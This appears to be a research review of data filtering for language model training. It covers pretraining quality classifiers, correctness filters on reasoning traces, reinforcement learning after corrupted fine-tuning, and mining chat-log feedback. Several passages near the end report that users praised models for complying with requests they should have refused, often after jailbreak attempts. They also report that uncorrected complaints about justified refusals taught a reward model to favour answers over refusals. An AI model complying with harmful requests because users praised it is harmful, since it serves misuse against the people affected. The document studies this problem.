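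Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered at different levels of strictness. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on a science benchmark generally rose, but for most good sets, the loss on the good set itself fell at first and then rose. For two good sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. Beyond some point, stricter filtering therefore made the text less like the good set as a whole. When they divided one good set into tenths by score, the loss kept falling on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest. They conclude that the filter works mainly by removing bad text, and that it also favours the part of the good set that most resembles the benchmarks.

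If filtering helps mostly by removing bad text, its benefit should shrink as models get better at ignoring it, which is what Mohri and colleagues found. However, their evidence is limited because they relied mainly on loss, and strict filtering can improve benchmark scores without improving loss. Their benchmark results agree with the main finding but are noisy and cover only three fairly easy tests.

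Benchmark results can also mislead, because they depend on which benchmarks are chosen. In the experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues, a filter aimed at ten standard benchmarks gave an average score of 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline's classifier. On 39 other benchmarks it gave 44.2, about two points below DCLM-Baseline. A filter aimed at those 39 matched DCLM-Baseline on both sets, although the two filters agreed on only 32% of the documents in their top tenth. Documents that one filter misses can therefore be as useful as those it picks.

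A language model predicted BETR's ranking more accurately than a simple word-based classifier did (82.4% against 75.4%), but training on the simple classifier's selection gave slightly better results (62.2 against 61.6). Gao had reported a related problem in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), where aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. Gao suggested that this happened because a quality score is only a proxy, and selecting too hard for it harms the real goal.

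### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would repeat the comparison by Mohri and colleagues with a pool of at least 100 billion tokens, ten times their largest. Their fitted curves predict how much compute it should take at that size for training on the raw pool to give better results than training on RefinedWeb. A crossover near that point would make the projection much more credible, while a later one, or none, would suggest that filters remain useful indefinitely.

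The experiment should include DCLM-Baseline, repeated as many times as helps, and a version of the full pool in which better documents appear more often. If that version performed best, the choice between a strict filter and none would matter much less. Researchers should give both dense and mixture-of-experts models the same later training, then test them on a wide range of tasks not used to design the filters.

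Researchers could test the effect of false statements separately by planting invented facts in the pool, varying the ratio of true to false versions, and training models of several sizes. If larger models are as likely as smaller ones to repeat the false version, then scale makes up for irrelevant text but not for false text, and developers will still need filters that check facts.

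## Whether filtering for correctness discards useful examples

Unlike web pages, many mathematics and programming problems come with an answer key or a set of tests. Developers who fine-tune a student model on a stronger model's worked solutions, called reasoning traces, can check the traces and keep only those that pass. Most of the traces that fail come from hard problems, so filtering raises the share of right answers but also lowers the share of hard problems.

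Suppose a model writes one trace for each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones right. Keeping only the traces with correct answers raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 100%, but lowers the share of hard problems from 50% to 10%. If the checker made no mistakes about final answers, its precision and recall for identifying correct answers are both perfect. But if the goal is to find traces that improve the student model, some of the 100 discarded traces may be false negatives.

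Further attempts can recover some of the hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 10%, ten attempts recover about 65% of the hard problems and 22 attempts about 90%. More attempts take more compute, and problems the model never solves stay out of the set.

### Cases in which filtering did not help

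Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write programs for competitive programming questions. They ran 445,618 of these programs on tests, and about a third passed. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on all the programs, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed. The last two columns give the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

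| Solutions used | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The full set has almost three times as many examples as the filtered one, which could explain its lead but not why the failed solutions also did better. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder questions. DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer reasoning on hard questions, so the failed set probably contained more text. The result suggests that training on a failed attempt at a hard question can help more than training on a correct solution to an easy one, but it doesn't show that failures are better than successes on the same question. The advantage was much smaller on CodeContests, at 0.2 points.

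In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with far fewer examples. Their method teaches a reasoning model to write less by trimming each training trace to about the length a model without long reasoning needs to reach the right answer. A model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. A model trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of long, exploratory traces. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the filtered one. On HMMT, the model trained on the filtered set also wrote shorter reasoning, averaging 9,300 tokens instead of 15,600.

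This is weak evidence against filtering. The filtered set was less than half the size of the unfiltered one, and each competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems in one competition and six in the other. Even the larger gap is only about 1.6 standard errors if each model answered each problem once, as the scores suggest. In the main results, which average 16 answers per problem, the same method with what appears to be the same model scored 32.7% on HMMT, about 20 points below its score in the filtering test. That difference is as large as the apparent effect of the filter. Both training sets also lowered the model's AIME score, which was 73.3% before tuning.

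Guha and colleagues compared filtering strategies by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples for each strategy and averaging its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. They tried several ways to remove bad answers, including checks by a language model and agreement with the majority of answers, and none gave a significant improvement. Selecting questions worked better, especially by difficulty or by the length of a language model's answers. Because every strategy used the same number of examples, a shortage of examples can't explain why the answer filters didn't help, but the filters may have changed the mix of problems, which could have cancelled a benefit from cleaner answers.

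### Wrong answers with mostly sound steps

A wrong final answer can follow many correct steps. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are nine ways to do this. One trace counted the same three programmes three times and reached nine by accident. Another divided the problem into the right cases, but miscounted the ways to choose two courses from three as six instead of three, and reached 15. A filter on final answers keeps the first trace and discards the second.

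A hand check of traces from Gemma-2-27B covered ten with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the counts were two and seven. These samples are tiny, though Bansal and colleagues also found right answers with wrong reasoning in their filtered data.

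Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solution: those written by humans, those from Gemma-2-27B with correct final answers, and those from Gemma-2-27B with wrong final answers. The table gives the best accuracy each model reached during training, in percent. There are no human-written solutions for Countdown, where the task is to make a target number from three or four given numbers.

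| Student and test | Human-written | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21 | 38 |

Training on model-written solutions with wrong answers beat training on human-written solutions in all six comparisons. Chandra and colleagues attribute this mainly to style, since text from a language model is closer to the student model's own output. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions for MATH. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20%, and that of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 30% to 37%. The 9-billion-parameter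 model also did better when trained on the paraphrases than on Gemma-2-27B's own correct solutions.

A team deciding whether to filter has to compare right and wrong answers from the same model, and the case for wrong answers is much weaker in that comparison. Training on right answers worked about twice as well on Countdown, where both sets had 7,131 examples. It also worked better on MBPP, where both sets had 354 examples and shared 250 problems, the closest match reported in any of these studies. Training on wrong answers scored one or two points higher on GSM8K, again with equal numbers of examples. But Gemma-2-27B produced wrong answers to only 594 of the GSM8K problems, even with 64 attempts at each, so those problems were probably harder than the random 594 in the correct set. This lead may therefore have the same cause as the one Ahmad and colleagues found.

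The benefit also depends on how wrong the steps are. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with the model's correct solutions to train Gemma-2-2B on MATH.

| Share of deliberately bad solutions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model scored 12% before fine-tuning and did worse after training only on nonsense solutions. Training only on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, slightly better than training on correct solutions with a quarter replaced by nonsense. Ordinary mistakes by a capable model are therefore much less harmful as training data than fabricated reasoning, although a check of final answers rejects both.

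### Cases in which filtering helped

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programs it had written. They prompted the model to write five solutions to each problem, each different from the ones before it. They compared training on all the solutions with training on only those that passed the tests. The table shows results on held-out problems, where coverage is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

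| Benchmark | Solutions kept by the filter | Single attempt: all | Filtered | Coverage: all | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | 75.7% | 76.7% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | 65.1% | 67.1% | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | 32.0% | 33.6% | 69.6% | 72.8% |

Filtering improved single-attempt accuracy on all three benchmarks. It made no clear difference to coverage on the first two but raised coverage by 3.2 points on DS-1000, where it had discarded 72% of the solutions. Fithian and colleagues did not replace the discarded solutions, so the filtered sets were smaller and covered a different mix of problems. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of correctness, and it used only one training run per set. If training on fewer solutions normally worsens results, the filtered sets did well despite being smaller.

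The disagreement with Ahmad and colleagues may come partly from who wrote the solutions. A strong teacher's failed attempt can contain methods that the student doesn't know. A model's own unfiltered solutions mostly teach it to do what it already does, whereas the tests add outside information about which solutions work. Consistent with this, Fithian and colleagues found that training on the model's own solutions, written independently and unfiltered, changed coverage by at most 3.4 points in either direction.

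Chandra and colleagues also trained models on the models' own solutions to the MATH problems. Gemma-2-2B gave right answers to only 1,295 of the 7,500 problems and wrong answers to 7,044, yet it scored 19% when trained on the right solutions and 15% when trained on the wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 23% and 20%. The teacher's strength can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemma-2-2B showed the same four-point gap between right and wrong solutions when they came from Gemma-2-27B.

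### Difficulty at a fixed number of examples

If filters do harm by removing hard problems, harder problems should train a better model even when their answers are less reliable. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPARQ* with problems that a language model had invented. They had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model try each problem 16 times and used its success rate to measure difficulty. They then dropped problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90%, and trained the model on solutions that matched the intended answer.

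The intended answer to a problem could itself be wrong. When Havrilla and colleagues had a stronger model solve the same problems, it disagreed with the intended answer more often on the harder ones. Training on harder problems nevertheless produced better models. With 32,768 problems and one solution to each, models trained on problems the student solved about 20% of the time scored over 2.5 points higher on MATH than models trained on problems it solved about 80% of the time. Because the number of examples was the same, this supports the idea that difficulty can outweigh some loss of accuracy. However, the student could still solve the hard problems some of the time, and each solution had passed a check, even if the check was sometimes wrong.

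Removing easy examples to make a training set harder doesn't always improve accuracy. The main training sets included every successful solution, so easy problems appeared more often than hard ones. In a separate experiment, Havrilla and colleagues removed three quarters of the solutions to any problem that the student solved at least half the time. With 100,000 generated problems, this raised accuracy by a negligible 0.075%. With 300,000, it cut the training set from 500,000 solutions to 350,000 and lowered accuracy. They suggest that once a set has enough hard problems, extra easy ones do no harm. All the removed solutions had already passed the check, so these results concern the balance of difficulty, not the removal of wrong answers.

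### Different faults, different effects

A checker of final answers treats all failed traces alike. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) compared discarding failed traces with repairing them, and then removed particular faults from the repaired traces. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote traces for 2,500 competition problems, many of which required proofs. A stronger model with a reference solution to each problem monitored the reasoning as it was written. When progress stopped, the stronger model cut the trace back to the last useful step and inserted a hint, and the first model continued from there. This produced 2,130 accepted traces, 1,362 of which contained hints.

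The same 4-billion-parameter student model was fine-tuned separately on each of five training sets. The last column shows how many of its 1,440 attempts (32 at each of 45 proof problems) scored at least 6 out of 7.

| Training set | Traces | AIME | Average proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unaided traces | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
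| All accepted traces, including repaired ones | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, without garbled traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without unproductive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

The first two rows show the effect of ordinary filtering. Keeping only correct traces removed 69% of the data and changed the mix of problems, but made little difference to the scores. Here too, a benefit from correctness may have offset a loss of hard problems. Adding the repaired traces to the correct ones clearly raised the average proof score, by 0.17. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that the stronger model supplied through its hints.

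The last two rows show the effect of removing two kinds of faulty trace, all of which had passed a check of the final solution. Mahdavi and colleagues first removed 121 garbled traces, mainly ones that the procedure had shortened badly or in which rough reasoning had ended up in the final solution. The number of high-scoring proofs rose from 25 to 41, while the average score fell slightly. They then removed 219 traces that had received the strongest hints without making progress. This hardly changed the number of high-scoring proofs, but the student finished its reasoning without a forced stop in 927 of 1,440 attempts, up from 820. The researchers had predicted both effects from records of how the traces were made. The proof test is small, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a team should look for the faults it wants the student to avoid.

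### Reinforcement learning after corrupted fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often prepares a model for reinforcement learning, so a good score after the first stage matters only if it leads to a better model after the second. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with deliberately corrupted training data. They took correct solutions from GSM8K, inserted six kinds of error that models commonly make, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through the later steps. They varied the position of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 versions of the training data, including one clean set. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on each version, then trained it with GRPO on the original problems and correct answers.

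The figures below are the share of test problems solved in at least one of two attempts. The corrupted row is the average of all versions with an error in every example.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Every example corrupted | 13.8% | about 60% |

After fine-tuning, the worst version was 43.57 points below the clean one and solved almost nothing. After reinforcement learning, no version was more than 1.83 points below the clean one. Accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy after it (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on how many attempts the test allowed), because nearly all the models finished with about the same accuracy.

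Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason. They tested this with examples that had the right layout but almost no content, such as the one-line sum 655 + 115 = 26. A model fine-tuned on eight of these and then trained with reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone. It also beat the model first fine-tuned on thousands of clean solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning on detailed solutions narrowed the range of methods the model tried later, but the two training sets differed in both size and content, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

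These results weaken the case for strictly filtering fine-tuning data when reinforcement learning follows. Accurate labels still matter for the reinforcement learning stage, because its rewards all came from a correct answer key, and wrong answers in that key can do lasting damage. A team that stops at fine-tuning can't rely on this recovery. Before reinforcement learning, examples with correct steps and a wrong final answer did the most harm, and those with wrong steps and the right answer did the least. This is a reason to check final answers when fine-tuning is the last stage, although the test scored only final answers.

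The study used one small model and one set of primary-school problems, which the untuned model could already solve 22% of the time. Once the model has learned the layout, most groups of attempts at such problems will include some correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. The model learns nothing from GRPO on problems where every attempt fails. The quality of the fine-tuning data could matter much more on those problems, since it may determine whether the model ever finds a correct answer.

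## Whether feedback extracted from conversations improves models

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key or tests, so the closest thing to a check on the response is often the user's next message, which may thank the model, correct it or repeat the question. Chat services collect huge numbers of these messages, and a language model can search them for feedback. In 2024, one group of researchers concluded that labels extracted this way improve models. In 2025, a second group used the same feedback categories and some of the same conversations, and found that the labels often don't help.

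### Extracting feedback from chat logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues divided feedback into five categories:

- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
- The user points out an error and explains how to fix it.
- The user points out an error without explaining how to fix it.
- The user asks for something the answer should have included.
- The user praises or thanks the model.

An annotator read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. In the remaining 223, the annotator found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of which were praise. The extractor, Mixtral-8x7B, picked out 134 passages, 58 of which matched the annotator's. It put only 38 of the 58 in the right category, but it never confused praise with complaints. In the full collection, it found around 15 negative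 examples for each positive one.

The researchers had no good way to make the extractor stricter. When they asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 to more than 96% of the feedback it found, and an automatic check would have removed most of the rest anyway, so a confidence threshold would have made little difference. A looser prompt without the five categories also failed. It returned 693 passages, and none of them matched the annotator's.

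### What the label adds to ordinary chats

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. As a control, they fine-tuned the largest model, Mistral-7B, on the same number of random chats. The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's.

| Training data | GPT-4 | Eurus | FsfairX |
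|---|---|---|---|
| Random chats | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Answers with extracted praise | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| The same, then preference training | 79% | 74% | 75% |

The original model had only been pretrained, so almost any set of chats would teach it how to hold a conversation. A copy with no further training would win 50% of the time against it. With GPT-4 as judge, training on random chats raised the win rate by 25 points and using the label to choose chats added 3 more, so the label accounts for about a tenth of the gain. With the other two judges, it accounts for a fifth to a third. All three judges favoured training on the praised answers, which suggests a real benefit, but the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the advantage over random chats. The two sets may also have differed in more than answer quality, because conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared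 with 2 for the whole collection.

The gap may be small because users seldom praise good answers. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that only 1.25% were positive feedback. They note that satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. A random sample of chats therefore contains many good answers that nobody praised, and even a perfect extractor of praise would have very low recall for good answers.

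*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that an answer without feedback isn't necessarily bad, and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction. This uneven feedback rules out the simple correction for missing labels, which works only if labels are missing at random.

The last row of the table shows the results of adding negative feedback. The researchers used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs, and scores rose by another 1 to 4 points.

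### How the reference annotation changes precision and recall

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the extraction prompt from the 2024 study against two sets of annotations, one sparse and one dense. The sparse set used the original annotations, cut into short excerpts that each ended in feedback. For the dense set, they labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They also wrote a new prompt with worked examples and ran both prompts on GPT-4o-mini.

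| Prompt and extractor | Reference annotation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Mixtral | 101 passages found by hand | 43% | 58% |
| Original, GPT-4o-mini | Sparse | 84% | 45% |
| New, GPT-4o-mini | Sparse | 100% | 69% |
| Original, GPT-4o-mini | Dense | 76% | 27% |
| New, GPT-4o-mini | Dense | 61% | 36% |

On the sparse annotation, the new prompt is better on both measures. On the dense annotation, it finds more feedback but makes more mistakes. Full conversations are a harder and more realistic test because they contain more feedback to miss and more ordinary messages to mistake for feedback. The dense figures are rough, though. Both tests used the same annotated conversations, but the published error counts imply that 84% of the messages contained feedback in the test of the original prompt and 67% in the test of the new one.

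The 2024 figures also depend on what counts as feedback. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked, then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extractor labeled the second question as a request for missing information, while the annotator considered it a new request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered many of the false positives similarly debatable. If the annotator had accepted half of the 76 false positives as feedback, precision would have risen to 72% and recall to 69%.

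### Correct extractions that make bad training labels

An extractor can correctly label a user as pleased with an answer that a model shouldn't learn from. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Requests that led to praise scored lowest for quality in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many of the praised answers followed attempts to bypass the model's safety training. Such requests scored highest in WildChat, perhaps because users were praising good answers to difficult requests. Praise can therefore be a better training label on one service than on another.

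Complaints have the reverse problem, because users also complain when a model rightly refuses. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, which scores answers, on about 186,000 feedback labels from WildChat. To favour precision, their extractor marked a message as neutral unless it found strong evidence of feedback, and the researchers later dropped the neutral messages. To improve recall, they recovered 12,310 likely positives from the neutral group by looking for messages close to praise in the same conversation and on a similar topic. To improve precision further, they corrected 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal.

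The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the better of two answers, with and without each correction.

| Training labels | Ordinary chat | Harmful request, refusal is better | Harmless request, answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 79.3% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 77.3% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the corrected refusals | 80.0% | 28.5% | 97.0% |

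The 572 labels were only 0.3% of the total, so correcting them hardly changed overall precision. But without the correction, the reward model learned to rate answers above refusals for almost any request. Its score for ordinary chat hardly changed, so testing only on ordinary chat would have missed the problem. The errors were so harmful because nearly all of them concerned refusals, which few other labels covered. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both collections.

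Other feedback is reasonable but personal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this correction might give vegan recipes to everyone. The researchers extracted negative feedback from real conversations and used a language model to classify whether each piece would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. It accepted 47.9%, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of 165 decisions. So even if every extraction were genuine feedback, fewer than half would be useful for improving the model's answers to everyone.

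### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues focused on negative feedback because of the problems with praise. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. They gave it either the request alone or the request with the original answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 conversations for each method. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini answer random requests, and also tried KTO on the original praised and criticised answers.

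The results below are for WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions and scores answers out of 10. WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users, and its scores can be negative. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
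| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The third and fourth rows test whether complaints identify requests that are especially useful for training. On MT-Bench, choosing requests by complaints raised Vicuna's score by 0.19 points and lowered Mistral's by the same amount. On WildBench, it lowered both models' scores, though Vicuna's fell by less than the variation between runs.

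The last row shows the effect of the complaints' content. Showing the complaints to GPT-4o-mini improved both models on MT-Bench but made both much worse on WildBench. With LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, the content made little difference on MT-Bench but again lowered both WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unstated wishes makes it worse at following detailed instructions. The vegan recipe shows how this could happen. The new answer satisfies a condition missing from the original request, so a student trained on it could learn to add conditions of its own.

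The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both studies, training on the original answers improved Mistral, which had not been trained to chat. Vicuna, which had been, gained almost nothing on MT-Bench and did worse on WildBench. Both studies also found that training on random conversations provides much of the benefit. The much higher scores in the lower rows are due in large part to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote better answers than the models in the logs.

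### Whether the judges are wrong

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers GPT-4o-mini wrote with the complaint to those it wrote without it. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the answers written with the complaint won only 48% of the time even when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that such results reflect faulty judges rather than useless feedback.

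A controlled test used 500 difficult questions with answers from a strong model. Four faulty versions of each answer were made, each with a different type of fault, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing crucial detail. The resulting 2,000 faulty answers were paired with simulated user complaints. Another 1,000 real cases were also collected. Two models revised each answer with and without the feedback. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a stronger model, judged whether each revision had fixed the fault and, separately, which revision was better overall. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the one without it did not.

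| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

(The first two figures for Qwen3-8B on planted faults are averages over the four types of fault. The paper's main text gives 42.7% and 77.9%.)

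The results on planted faults are good evidence of a problem with judges. The researchers knew what the faults were, and human annotators largely agreed with the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed them (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge could recognise the faults when it compared each original answer with the faulty version, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions without feedback made more changes to style, which seem to have distracted it from the remaining fault.

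The results on real conversations are much weaker. Kappa was only 0.24, on 63 examples, so the verdicts on which answers were fixed are unreliable. The measure also favours revisions made with feedback, because it scores answers on whether they do what the user asked for, and only one of the two revision prompts included that request. The judge may sometimes have been right to prefer an answer that was counted as unfixed.

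Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, though they expect their findings to hold for training. But judge bias doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' training results. A general bias against answers informed by feedback should have lowered scores on both benchmarks, but with the same kind of judge, scores rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench.

An earlier study, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows how hard this bias is to correct. The researchers extracted complaints from WildChat and had models write new answers that followed the users' preferences. As a judge, GPT-4 often preferred answers written without those preferences until it was given a checklist of what the user wanted. A checklist helps a judge notice a missing correction, but it also makes the judge reward answers for following purely personal requests.

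In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test with planted faults, reducing a complaint to a negative label lost about two thirds of its benefit. When the simulated user explained how to fix the fault, the share of answers that the two models fixed was 9 and 32 percentage points higher than without feedback. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the gains were 3 and 10 points.

### Filtering the rewritten answers

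Jin and colleagues used the content of complaints but filtered the results heavily. They classified 26.5% of WildChat messages as new attempts at a request that included some feedback. Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers in response to this feedback, and DPO then trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. They applied several filters:

- They kept only users who gave meaningful feedback and had between 3 and 100 conversations, because heavier users were often automated programs.
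- They dropped any revision that a reward model scored below the original answer, taking into account a summary of the user's preferences.
- They dropped pairs in which the original answer was short or had a very low score, since unclear requests tend to produce such answers.
- They dropped pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, because large gaps often come from requests that can be read in several ways.

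Training improved results by 23.4 points in a test based on individual users and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks with the filters on answer quality, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without them. This is the strongest evidence that precision matters when models learn from conversations. However, the filters select for useful training pairs rather than correctly extracted feedback, so a stricter extractor might not have the same effect.

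In the test based on individual users, about 70% of the improvement was possible without the feedback. The original Llama model's answers beat ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. This rose to 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without the feedback, and to 52.0% after training on answers rewritten with it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of chatbot answers, the two methods were almost equal, at 34.7% without the feedback and 35.2% with it. Feedback may have helped more in the user-based test because the judge was given a summary of each user's preferences. The reward-model filter could also have discarded real corrections if it had the same bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe.

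Other developers also discard most of the available feedback. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a system that turns each complaint into explicit rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style", and drops conversations that yield no rules. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot system in public use, whose developers trained models to predict many kinds of user reaction. They selected fine-tuning examples using only the most reliable predictions, which were how likely a user was to continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

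### Learning from the next message without a label

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid extraction altogether. Their method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, first from the conversation up to that point, and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is

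log(probability with the next message / probability without it).

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The model is less likely to write the extra words when it can see that reply. If the probability of one of them falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the signal is close to zero. The method therefore gives each message a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. In 24 illustrative examples, unrelated messages did produce signals near zero.

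They also tested whether selecting conversations still helps. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection by Shi and colleagues that keeps about 3% of WildChat, and on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Training conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Exact instructions | Maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
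| Random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |

Training on selected conversations instead of random ones improved every score, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Random conversations still helped on three of the five tests and did little harm on the others, so the method is fairly robust to irrelevant messages. But because both sets were the same size, the comparison measures the benefit of choosing better conversations without measuring any loss from discarding the rest. The full collection is many times larger than either set.

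The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B directly on those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because the answers came from older models. Praise is also of limited value because an answer that pleased a user in 2023 may be worse than what a newer model would write.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave, so praise for a harmful answer could reinforce that behaviour.

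### The missing experiment

None of these studies extracted feedback from the same conversations at several thresholds and trained a model on each set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested in 2024 that different uses might need different balances of precision and recall, but they had no working confidence score for adjusting the balance. A team could get such a score by running ten versions of the prompt over the same conversations and counting how many versions select each message. It could then accept messages selected by at least nine versions, at least five, or at least one.

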